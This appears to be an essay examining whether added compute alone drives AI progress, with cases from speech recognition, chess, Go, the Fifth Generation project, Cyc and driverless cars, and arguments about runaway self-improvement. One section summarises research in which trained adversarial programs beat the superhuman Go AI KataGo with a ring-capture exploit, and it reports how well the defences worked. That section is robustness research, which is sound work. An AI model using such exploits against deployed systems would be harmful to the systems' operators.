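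A change of method ended the plateau, and cheaper compute made the method practical. Levinson was partly right, since small refinements of the old systems were not enough. Fortner describes a 2009 proposal in which speech researchers called for a different method, "cognition-derived recognition", which would have required them to learn how the brain processes language. The neural networks reached roughly human accuracy without that knowledge, which is evidence against Fortner's larger claim that machines would need human-like understanding before they could transcribe speech well. Anyone who had extended the trend of the 1990s would also have been wrong, because it stopped for several years while computers kept getting faster.

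### Thorstad's case against runaway growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad is willing to suppose that machines will approach human intelligence. He doubts many forecasters' expectation that AI systems will then improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Even steady exponential growth may be too slow for this. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and 20 years with a doubling every two years. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, by contrast, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

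Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt:

- Such growth would be extraordinary, so its advocates need correspondingly strong evidence.
- Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.
- A process with many parts can go no faster than its slowest part, so a machine that designs quickly may still have to wait for experiments.
- Physical limits, such as the supply of energy, constrain hardware.
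- Large increases in computing power have brought only modest increases in performance.

On the last point, *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, notes that the number of transistors on a circuit rose 33-million-fold in 50 years. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad concludes that people should give the hypothesis a low probability until its advocates meet the burden of proof. As a warning, he cites a 1960 model of world population that fitted the data of its time and predicted an infinite population by 2026.

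Thorstad called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible" in his 2022 working paper but softened this to "undersupported" in the published version. The milder claim is easier to defend, because the five reasons make runaway growth doubtful without ruling it out.

David Chalmers, another philosopher, replies in *The Singularity*, the term he uses for the intelligence explosion that Good described. He argues that small differences in design ability can lead to very large differences in the designs. Alan Turing's brain was not very different from an average one, but he helped to invent the computer, which most people could not have done. If this holds in general, a slightly better designer could produce a much better successor. But the example is a single step, taken when the field was new and some of its best ideas were still undiscovered. It gives little reason to expect equally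 large steps after a thousand improvements.

Bostrom's reply concerns how hard each improvement is. He writes the rate of improvement as

dI/dt = O/R

where I is the system's intelligence, O is the skilled effort that goes into improving it, and R is "recalcitrance", or how strongly the system resists improvement. Once the system does most of the work itself, O is roughly proportional to I. If R then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If R falls in proportion to 1/I, the rate is proportional to I², and intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date. If R rises in proportion to I, the two cancel and growth is only linear. Bostrom suggests that R might be low near human level, for instance because a system could quickly read everything people have written, or because a single missing insight had been holding it back. Each of these would make the system more capable once. To keep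 R low over many generations of machines, something has to replace the advantages that earlier generations used up.

This dispute matters more for Kurzweil's 2045 date than for his 2029 date, which doesn't require machines to improve themselves. Records of AI systems doing AI research can help settle the dispute. If equal amounts of research effort bring equal or larger gains over several generations of systems, Thorstad is probably wrong. If the effort needed for each gain keeps rising as fast as the systems' ability to supply it, Bostrom's fast scenarios fail.

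### Dreyfus, Searle and a different kind of doubt

Allen and Greaves wrote that a singularity "might one day occur", so they disagreed with Kurzweil about timing. Some philosophers make the deeper objection that computing is the wrong kind of process.

Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI research in the 1960s. He argued that people rely on bodily skill and a feel for the situation, which nobody can write down as rules. AI programs of the time ran on explicit rules, so he concluded that faster machines would not make them intelligent, and he compared their progress to climbing a tree to reach the moon. Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores reached a similar conclusion about language in 1986. Defenders of AI can now reply that neural networks learn skills from examples without anyone stating the rules. That answers Dreyfus's objection to rules, but he also thought that intelligence needs a body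 and human concerns. A system without a body that coped reliably with unfamiliar everyday situations would be strong evidence against him.

In 1980, John Searle imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese but follows written instructions for answering Chinese questions. The person gives perfect answers without understanding them. A computer also only follows instructions for manipulating symbols, so Searle concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding, whatever the machine can do. The best-known reply is that the whole system of person, instructions and paper understands Chinese, even though the person doesn't.

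Searle's argument, even if it is correct, doesn't affect forecasts about the work machines can do. Kurzweil could still win his bet with Kapor if the program understood nothing, since the judges see only text messages. For the same reason, no test score could refute Searle. His argument applies to Kurzweil's claims about machine consciousness, which evidence about computing power can't establish.

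### Whether scaling language models is enough

The current dispute is mostly about language models, and several of the sceptics helped to create the methods they now doubt.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta for many years, makes the objection closest to Dreyfus's. He argues that acting intelligently requires a model of the physical world that can predict the results of actions, and that text contains too little information to build one. He concludes that a system trained to predict words will not reach human-level intelligence, however large it gets. LeCun wants developers to train systems on video and other sensory data to predict abstract features of what happens next instead of every detail.

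Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, objects for a different reason. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". He said that today's models need far more examples than people do and apply what they learn less widely, and that making them a hundred times larger would not transform them. He still expected systems that learn as well as people within about five to 20 years.

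Sara Hooker, who formerly led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, points out that small recent models often outperform much larger ones from a year or two before. She concludes that size is a poor guide to capability and that developers should look for gains elsewhere. Her evidence is consistent with steady progress, but it counts against forecasts that treat training compute as its main cause. The psychologist Gary Marcus argued in 2022 that larger neural networks would keep making things up and failing in unexpected ways, and that reliable systems would need to combine networks with explicit symbolic reasoning.

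The heads of the large AI companies answer this objection mainly by pointing to past progress. Altman, for example, claims that intelligence follows the logarithm of resources. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that people had announced a barrier at every stage of scaling, and that each time developers had either found a way round it or got past it by scaling further. Finding a way round a barrier required a new method, which is what Sutskever says the field needs now.

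Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what counts as scaling. Since 2024, developers have greatly improved models by training them to reason at length before they answer. Amodei's side counts this as more scaling, because the gains grow with the compute used. A sceptic can call it a new idea that made up for slowing progress from the old method. Unless both sides agree on a definition beforehand, each can claim any success as evidence for its view.

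They could test their views with a fixed definition. If a developer added only compute and data to a current language model and got a system that learned an unfamiliar job from about as much instruction as a new employee needs, LeCun and Sutskever would be wrong about the limits of the method. Marcus would be wrong too if the system also worked reliably without a symbolic component. The case for scaling would be weaker if developers increased compute tenfold twice and saw no improvement on tests that still had room for it. A slowdown caused only by a shortage of money or electricity would be little evidence about the method, though it would still make forecasts that give a date wrong.

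## Chess and Go

Chess fits the resource assumption better than almost any other AI problem. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a computer could play it. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using recognisably the same method on far faster hardware. That method never produced a strong Go program, even though Go looked like a larger version of the same problem.

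### Searching a tree of moves

A chess program of Shannon's kind chooses a move in four steps:

1. It lists every legal move, every reply to each of those, and so on to a fixed depth. The resulting positions branch like a tree.
2. It scores the positions at the ends of the branches with a formula, for example by counting a pawn as 1 and a queen as 9 and adding points for a safe king.
3. It works backwards, assuming that each player always picks the move with the best outcome for that player.
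4. It plays the move that leads to the best score it can guarantee.

A ply is a single move by one player. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking one ply further ahead multiplies the number of positions to score by about 35. Programs can skip branches that can't affect the choice of move, which at best reduces the factor to about six. Even then, a machine ten times faster can search only a little over one ply further.

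That extra ply added a fairly steady amount of playing strength. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them. When the Deep Blue team planned its hardware, it expected each tenfold increase in speed to add 200 points. The team's first machine, Chiptest, examined 50,000 positions a second, according to *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, a 1997 BYTE magazine article. Deep Blue averaged 200 million. By the team's rule, that 4,000-fold increase would add about 720 points, roughly the gap between a strong amateur and the world champion.

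Deep Blue's designers relied on more than speed. In their slides for the Hot Chips conference, they called chip speed "secondary" to fitting everything on one chip, including every scoring term they could find in chess books and extra terms for the known weaknesses of computers. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) list the complex scoring formula and a database of grandmaster games among the reasons for the victory, alongside the 480 chips.

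### Forecasts of a computer champion

Kurzweil predicted the result well. In a 1990 book, quoted in Ross Dawson's *Ray Kurzweil*, he wrote that a computer would become champion "before the end of the century". The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* gives his date as 1998. Either way, he was at most three years late. He based the forecast on how many moves ahead a program would need to look to play at that level. This was close to an ideal grind forecast, because programmers already had the method and decades of results showed how much play improved with faster machines.

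In 1957, with no record of past progress to go on, Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years (Open Philanthropy 2016). Ten years later, the program MacHack IV drew one game and lost four in its first tournament. Thompson, Ge and Manso, in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, find that chess programs improved by an average of 37.6 Elo points a year between 1957 and 2019. At that rate, a program gains fewer than 400 points in ten years, but a novice is well over 1,000 points below a champion. Simon's forecast was about 30 years too early, though faster machines did eventually solve the problem.

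Better software could have beaten Kasparov sooner, and without Deep Blue's hardware. Thompson, Ge and Manso cite a calculation that a modern chess program would have reached his level on an ordinary 1994 PC. Nobody had such a program in 1994, and compute has since helped people write one. The developers of Stockfish, a leading chess program, still ask volunteers to lend processor time to help improve it, and they say the current version beats any human even on old or low-end hardware.

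### Why the recipe failed at Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board, trying to surround territory and each other's stones. The first player has 361 possible moves and the second has 360 replies. The table shows how long a machine with Deep Blue's speed would take to examine every sequence of moves from the start of each game.

| Plies ahead | Chess sequences | Time | Go sequences | Time |
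|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 2 millionths of a second | 130,000 | Under a thousandth of a second |
| 4 | 197,000 | A thousandth of a second | 17 billion | 84 seconds |
| 6 | 119 million | 0.6 seconds | 2.1 × 10^15 | 4 months |

Scoring positions was even harder. In chess, adding up the pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead. A single Go stone is worth little by itself, and its value depends on where the other stones are and which groups will survive (IEEE Spectrum, 2014). Experts judge this partly by feel, and programmers couldn't turn that judgement into a good formula. A deeper search doesn't help much if the program can't tell whether the positions it reaches are good.

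In 2007, Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's main designers, proposed applying brute-force search to Go and expected a champion-level machine within ten years, according to Reliable Plant's *Brute-force analysis needed to master complex game*. In Numenware's *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?*, a blogger replied that Monte Carlo tree search, a newer method, was the most promising approach. Hsu's date turned out to be right, though the method that succeeded was closer to the one the blogger favored.

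Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, avoids the scoring formula. The program plays the game out from a given position to the end with largely random moves, then records who won. It repeats this thousands of times, favoring moves that have won more often. Programs soon reached the level of an advanced amateur on a small 9 × 9 board. In 2008 MoGo's developers ran their program on a supercomputer, hoping to beat a professional on the full board, but the best programs remained at amateur level for several more years.

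### What AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero added

The company DeepMind combined this search with neural networks in a program called AlphaGo. A policy network, first trained on the moves of strong human players, cut the number of branches by estimating which moves were worth considering. A value network estimated who was winning, which nobody had managed to do with a formula. It learned from millions of positions in games that the program played against itself.

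AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, 4–1 the next year. Thompson, Ge and Manso estimate from a rough count of processors that it had about 7,500 times as much compute as Deep Blue. But a machine 7,500 times faster than Deep Blue would search fewer than two extra plies of the full Go tree, and it would still have no good way to score the positions it reached.

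With Go, experts were too pessimistic. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at the game. Shortly before AlphaGo succeeded, experts still thought success was at least ten years away, according to Google Research's *AlphaGo*. They could reasonably extrapolate from the slow progress of existing programs but could not account for a method that nobody had yet made work.

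AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, learned without any human games. It started with the rules and a network that chose moves at random, and improved by repeating a loop:

1. The network guides a tree search for each move in a game that the program plays against itself.
2. Because the search examines many continuations, it usually finds a better move than the network's first guess.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its first guess matches the search's choice more closely, and so that it predicts the winner better.
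4. The improved network guides the next games.

DeepMind reported that after three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to none, while running on 4 of Google's specialised chips instead of 48. Self-play turns compute into training data, so developers never run out of examples. But it depends on the game having exact rules and an undisputed winner, since otherwise the program would have nothing reliable to learn from.

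### The price of steady gains

Thompson, Ge and Manso measured how performance rose with compute in these two games and in three practical fields.

| Field | Change that goes with ten times the compute | Share of variation in performance that compute explains |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Three-day weather forecasts | Error lower by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% |
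| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

In each row, as in the invented handwriting example, every tenfold increase in compute brings a fixed gain. Chips got cheaper, but the owners' costs still rose by orders of magnitude over long periods. In chess, hardware costs peaked with Deep Blue and then fell, because people preferred cheaper machines once it had beaten Kasparov.

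The percentages probably overstate compute's contribution. Compute and software both improved over the years, so comparing compute with performance also attributes to compute any software gains that kept pace with it. Thompson, Ge and Manso reply that engineers in these fields have tested extra compute directly, and that owners would be unlikely to have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on something that didn't help. This is good evidence that compute improves performance, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from compute. The protein-folding figure is especially uncertain because it comes from only five systems. The much lower share for Go fits its history, in which new methods produced some of the largest jumps.

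### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, drew a general conclusion from cases like these. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues as follows:

1. AI researchers try to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run these programs stop improving, and the built-in knowledge even holds back further progress.
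4. Compute keeps getting cheaper, so general methods that can use ever more of it eventually win by a large margin.

He names two such methods, search and learning, and concludes that researchers should build in the means of discovering knowledge, not the knowledge itself. Go supports this conclusion well, because AlphaGo Zero surpassed its predecessor without studying human games. Chess is weaker evidence because, although Deep Blue won mostly by search, its designers had built extensive knowledge from chess books into its chips.

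In *A Better Lesson*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objects that people still supply the ingenuity, but at a different stage. He gives the example of the convolutional neural networks that recognise objects in photographs. Their designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in the picture, because making a network learn this would multiply the computation needed for training. People also have to choose each network's structure and prepare its training data. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) had similarly credited progress in game-playing to a better understanding of the problems and major new algorithms as well as to hardware.

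The general methods Sutton credits had to be discovered. He writes that success came when massive computation became available and "a means was found to put it to good use", but he doesn't say how long it took to find. Albert Zobrist wrote his dissertation on computer Go in 1970. Monte Carlo tree search came 36 years later, in 2006, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Someone who had accepted the bitter lesson in 1970 would have known to look for a general method, but not what it was or when anyone would find it.

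Sutton could answer that each discovery serves many problems. DeepMind soon used essentially the same loop to train programs for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, so chess and shogi did not each need an insight as large as AlphaGo's. If a few ideas cover most of what human intelligence does, the resource assumption depends on only a few lucky discoveries. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that compute plus general methods has kept winning, but asks which problems are similar enough to search and learning for this to continue. Board games are about as close to search and learning as a problem can be, since a program can quickly try millions of moves and find out exactly what each one leads to.

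### Superhuman programs that lose to weak play

Even in Go, a huge investment of compute left a weakness that beginners can learn to avoid. KataGo, a free program that learns in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat it. The attacking program learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could look up how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but could not see the network's internal numbers.

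The first attack worked when KataGo played without search. The attacker steered the game into positions where KataGo passed too early, which ended the game with the attacker ahead on points. A simple rule against early passing stopped this attack completely. The researchers then repeated the training against the corrected program and found a more serious flaw. The new attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's network usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

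This attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits (search steps) per move, more than enough for superhuman play. Extra search helped KataGo somewhat. The attacker won 82% of 50 games at a million visits per move, and 72% at ten million. But ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

Amateurs easily beat the attacking program. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from its games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

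KataGo's developers responded by starting a small fraction of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker stopped winning, but it won again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One of the others alternated nine rounds of training an attacker with nine rounds of training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, the kind of network that most language models use, in case the convolutional design was causing the weakness.

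| Defence | Visits per move | Games that a newly trained attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Further training on ring positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same research, reports that the attacker's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% at 65,536 visits. Another attacker was trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the program from the nine-round defence. It beat that program in 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096.

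Tseng and colleagues found that training KataGo against any attack they already had took little compute, but it did not learn the general idea. A slightly different ring defeated it again, although people who understand one version can easily handle the others. The researchers suspect that self-play is partly to blame, because a program that plays only copies of itself has no opponent that exploits their shared blind spot. More of the same training would then mostly produce more games without the positions the program needs. They think training against a much larger collection of attacks might solve the problem, but in their nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. They also suggest changing the training method, for example by having a varied group of programs play one another.

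In July 2026 KataGo released its first official version that supports transformers, and its developers say these networks are stronger and more efficient than all its earlier ones. The transformer that lost 78% of its games was weaker than KataGo, so its defeats don't show how the new networks would do. But KataGo was already superhuman when the ring attack first beat it, so the new networks' greater strength is only weak evidence that they would resist the attack.

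## The Fifth Generation project, Strategic Computing and Cyc

The designers of Deep Blue had decades of results showing that their method improved with faster machines. Three large programmes of the early 1980s aimed at much broader machine intelligence without any such record, and all three missed their main aims. Japan started its Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982, DARPA started the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, and the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984.

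### Rules and inference

All three programmes relied heavily on rule-based AI. In this approach, people write down knowledge as facts and rules in a formal language, and a program called an inference engine combines them to reach new conclusions. For example, from "every employee has a manager" and "Ana is an employee", the engine concludes that Ana has a manager. By 1980 this approach was producing useful expert systems, which give advice in one narrow field. The three programmes tried to extend it to much broader intelligence.

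An example from Cyc shows why that takes so many rules. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc found a possible case of insider dealing. It had an organisational chart showing that two people had sat next to each other several years earlier, and it applied a rule:

If A sits next to B, then A knows B.

This rule is reasonable for desks in an office but wrong for seats on a train, so it needs a condition about the kind of seat. It also needs exceptions for people who work different shifts and for someone who was on leave all year. To apply those exceptions, the program needs the facts that people on different shifts are in the office at different times and that two people usually have to be in the same place at the same time to meet.

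Adults know all this without ever having read it. Lenat (1995) gives other examples: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. He refers to "a million more like them".

More rules also mean more work for the inference engine, because chains of reasoning branch like the moves in a chess program's search. If ten rules apply at every step and the engine tries every chain, a computer a thousand times faster gets only three steps further in the same time. Programmers can add hints about which rules to try first, but writing the hints takes additional work.

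### Japan's Fifth Generation project

The Japanese plan was unusually specific. JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979–1980* (1981), from a centre that worked with government and industry, called for prototypes by 1990. It set these targets, among others:

| System | Target |
|---|---|
| Translation between several languages | 100,000 words; 90% accurate, with people correcting the rest; at most 30% of the cost of human translation |
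| Answering questions in professional fields | At least 5,000 words and 10,000 inference rules |
| Typewriter that takes dictation | 10,000 words; corrects speech errors by itself |
| Recognising speakers by voice | A few hundred people or more |
| Understanding pictures | About 100,000 stored items |

The computers were to perform between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences a second, each a single step like the one about Ana's manager. Computers of the time performed 10,000 to 100,000 a second.

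The government and the computer companies set up an institute called ICOT to run the project. In *Aim of the Project*, ICOT describes "logical inference using knowledgebases" as the central function of future computers. It therefore chose logic programming, in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out the answers. Its research director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, also called logic programming "extremely well suited to natural language processing" in *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems* (1987).

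*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. According to *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992), their parallel computers, which split a task among many processors, performed 100 million inferences a second. This was the bottom of the planned speed range. The engineers also wrote an operating system of about 133,000 lines in their own logic language, which many computer scientists had thought unsuitable for the job.

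But ICOT did not deliver the translation system or the dictation typewriter. In June 1992 the New York Times reported that the project had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted (reproduced in Watkins, *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*). The government was offering the software free to anyone.

Wolfgang Bibel, a German logic researcher, nevertheless judged the project an outstanding success. He considered how the world would have differed without it, and credited it with training hundreds of researchers and bringing Japanese computer science international respect. He thought it meaningless to check basic research against the 1981 targets. He also suggested that the planners had included a vision for political reasons, and that the public had mistaken it for the final targets. This is hard to accept for translation, because the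 plan lists figures for its accuracy and cost under the heading of targets. Bibel admits that his sympathy for the project may have biased him.

Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) similarly defend the project in *Japan's technology policy*, saying that improving Japan's industrial competitiveness "was never the goal". Yet the 1981 plan lists meeting international competition among the purposes of the new computers. The project may well have been worthwhile as basic research, but a test of the resource assumption has to judge it against its original aims.

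John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had predicted this mixed result. In his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), he wrote that building parallel computers for logic programming was straightforward engineering and would almost certainly succeed, but that common sense required scientific discoveries that "cannot be scheduled in advance". When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on common sense, he learned that nobody was. The project is therefore a weaker test than its budget suggests. Most of the money went into a problem that engineers knew how to solve, so the project can't show what the same money would have achieved on common sense.

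### Strategic Computing

DARPA's programme was partly a response to Japan's. War on the Rocks puts the cost of the US programme at over $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. DARPA paid for better chips, parallel computers and AI software at the same time, and expected to combine them. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, quoted in the encyclopaedia article *Strategic Computing Initiative*, say the resulting machine was meant to run ten billion instructions a second to "see, hear, speak, and think like a human".

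Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* lists the programme's three military applications as an assistant for Air Force pilots, battle-management software for the Navy, and robotic vehicles for the Army. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, the planners chose applications that would interest the armed services and use the capabilities they expected from the rest of the research. The quality of the applications therefore depended on the results of that research.

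McCarthy had warned against this way of working in the same 1983 review. The managers of the Apollo moon programme could plan all the way to the landing because they didn't depend on new scientific discoveries. They pushed the planned work and cut everything else. McCarthy thought it would be disastrous to do the same in AI, where nobody could predict which research would matter.

By the late 1980s it was clear that Strategic Computing would not produce the machine DARPA had hoped for. The Army's vehicle could slowly follow a test road, but DARPA never got a combined system that could see, speak and think. Gwern's *ARPA and SCI* calls the results mixed and suggests that many of the goals were premature. That explanation is more favourable to the resource assumption than McCarthy's, because the same plan might still have worked with the computers of a later decade.

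### Cyc

Lenat worked on the problem that ICOT had not addressed. His earlier programs had made promising discoveries and then stopped making progress, and he concluded that they lacked background knowledge. He began Cyc at a research consortium that American computer companies had formed in response to Japan, and in 1994 he moved it to a new company, Cycorp.

Lenat's plan had two stages, according to a history of the project by Yuxi Liu quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025). Staff would first enter millions of facts and rules by hand. Once this "knowledge pump" was primed, Cyc would learn by reading ordinary text and carrying out its own scientific experiments. Lenat therefore expected the long period of manual work to end once Cyc could learn on its own.

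In 1986 he estimated that Cyc would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work, and probably twice as much. By 2017 his team had spent about 2,000 person-years, which matched his higher estimate. They had also entered some 24 million rules and assertions, nearly 50 times his higher estimate of 500,000 rules, although many were simple assertions and not general rules. Liu's *Cyc* gives totals of 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or about $7 a rule.

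Cyc found paying customers in finance and medicine. But MIT Technology Review reported in 2016 that the people preparing Cyc for a customer still interviewed experts and read the customer's documents to enter the knowledge it needed. The second stage of Lenat's plan was supposed to make most of that work unnecessary.

Liu concludes that Cyc failed and shows no evidence of general intelligence. He also complains of Cycorp's secrecy, so his verdict rests partly on what the company never demonstrated in public. But if Cyc had begun to teach itself by reading, Cycorp would have had strong commercial reasons to show it. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, is kinder and calls Cyc a "magnificent experiment", but he never managed to use it himself.

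### Whether the method was wrong

One explanation of the three failures is that rules and logic were the wrong method, so more money would not have helped. Rules did work in narrow fields. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, told a scientific meeting that Japanese companies were adopting them "without endless analysis and discussion", according to Stanford University News Service. An expert system for one kind of machine can ignore everything unrelated to that machine. In a system meant to deal with anything, each new situation can require another exception to the existing rules.

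Cyc is the best evidence for this explanation because it went on for so long. Its staff could buy faster computers every year. If price-performance doubled only every two years, a given sum bought over 700,000 times as much computing in 2023, when Lenat died, as in 1984. Cyc also had the labour its founder had asked for, but neither the computing nor the labour enabled it to learn by itself.

One defence of Cyc is that Lenat underestimated the number of rules. Marcus offers another in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, arguing that getting machines to represent and reason about common sense "still must be done", whether or not Cyc was the way to do it. Developers of language models have made a good deal of progress on this without writing the rules. People rarely state that half a table isn't a table, but they write constantly about tables, and a model trained on enough of that text usually answers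 such questions correctly. Lenat was right that machines need this knowledge, but he thought people would first have to enter millions of pieces of it by hand. Cyc is the clearest example of the built-in human knowledge that Sutton criticises in "The Bitter Lesson".

### Whether the hardware was too weak

The other explanation is that the computers were much too slow. JIPDEC counted 100 to 1,000 ordinary instructions for each logical inference, so ICOT's final machines ran the equivalent of roughly 10^10 to 10^11 instructions a second. DARPA was aiming for 10^10. Moravec estimated the brain's equivalent at 10^14, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times as many.

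The gap is far wider for the method that later worked. The fastest supercomputers of 1990 performed around 10^10 FLOP per second. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. One of those supercomputers would have needed more than 60 million years to do that much computation. Finishing in 90 days would have required over 250 million of them, which at $10 million each would have cost about 100 times the world's economic output in 1990. Most of the text that developers train these models on didn't exist in digital form then either.

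Less ambitious neural networks were closer to being possible. AlexNet won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and persuaded many researchers to take up deep neural networks. Training it took roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP, which a top supercomputer of 1990 could have done in about a year and a half, if someone had collected the million or so labelled photographs it was trained on. But researchers usually need many attempts to get a new method to work, and they could hardly have made them at a year and a half each.

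Both explanations are therefore partly right, but about different methods. Rule-based systems did not reach general intelligence even with faster computers, while large neural networks could not have been trained on the computers of the time. A bigger budget for Strategic Computing would have paid for more rule-based systems, but still not for enough compute to train large neural networks. It might have supported more researchers with unusual ideas, as McCarthy wanted, but nobody can say how much sooner that would have led to today's methods.

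Waiting for ordinary computers to improve also had advantages over spending on specialised ones. Bibel concedes that by the time a specialised computer was ready, ordinary ones had often improved enough to make up for not being specialised. If ordinary computers double in speed every two years, it takes them less than seven years to catch up with a special design that started out ten times faster, and ICOT's project lasted longer than that.

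### The reply that it was not enough yet

A supporter of the resource assumption can argue that all three programmes needed more money, more rules or faster computers. This argument is sometimes correct. For example, Herbert Simon's forecast of a computer chess champion failed in 1967, but faster computers eventually made one possible.

A success would prove the claim that some amount of resources will solve a problem, but no failure could disprove it, because the claim doesn't specify the amount. A failure after spending $1 billion shows only that the amount is more than $1 billion, and a failure after $10 billion shows only that it is more than $10 billion.

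Failures can still make it less likely that a method will ever work. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that it will never work at any price, and you divide the other 50% equally among six ranges of cost, each ten times the last, from $1 million up to $1 trillion. Someone then spends $1 billion without success, which rules out the three lowest ranges. The chance that the method will never work rises to 67%, and the chance that another tenfold increase in spending will be enough is only 11%. Someone who started out more confident in the method than you would still be more confident than you, but should be less confident than before.

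The claim is refutable only if its supporters name a target, a maximum cost and a date before the work starts. They need the date because falling prices may eventually bring any fixed amount of compute within the budget, and the maximum cost because they could otherwise say that nobody spent enough. A programme that gets the full amount and doesn't reach the target by the date then refutes the claim, even if a later one succeeds with a million times the compute.

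Japan's translation target shows how to choose the cost limit. Customers have little reason to pay more for a machine translation than for a human one of the same quality, so the limit should be no higher than the price of human work. JIPDEC set it at 30% of that price. A translation system from a separate Japanese government project later went into daily use on scientific abstracts. Its dictionary had 540,000 words, over five times JIPDEC's target, but people still had to edit the text before and after translation. The total cost was about 60% of that of human translators, twice what the 1981 plan allowed.

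## Driverless cars

Twenty years after it started Strategic Computing, DARPA tried again to get vehicles to drive themselves. This time it offered a prize for driving a set course and left the engineering to anyone who wanted to enter. Nobody won the $1 million prize in March 2004, because none of the 15 finalists finished the desert route from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada. The best covered a little over seven miles. In October 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course. 195 teams had entered (DARPA 2014), and Stanford University's team won $2 million with a time of 6 hours 53 minutes.

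The desert courses had no traffic, but in the 2007 Urban Challenge vehicles had to merge, park and negotiate intersections among other cars in a staged town. According to Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007), 11 of 35 semifinalists reached the final, where the top three shared $3.5 million. DARPA records that six vehicles finished, the fastest in just over four hours. Anyone who extrapolated the progress from 2004 to 2007 would have expected driverless cars on real streets within a few years. Google hired several of the leading competitors and in 2009 started the project that became Waymo, which Google's parent, Alphabet, still controls.

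### The promises and the money

Executives in the 2010s often named a year.

| Forecast | What they promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people would ride in driverless cars within five years | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020 |
| Ford, 2016 | Robotaxis without a steering wheel, in large numbers, by 2021 | Ford never launched them |
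| General Motors, 2017 | A large robotaxi service in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise opened a small one in 2022 |
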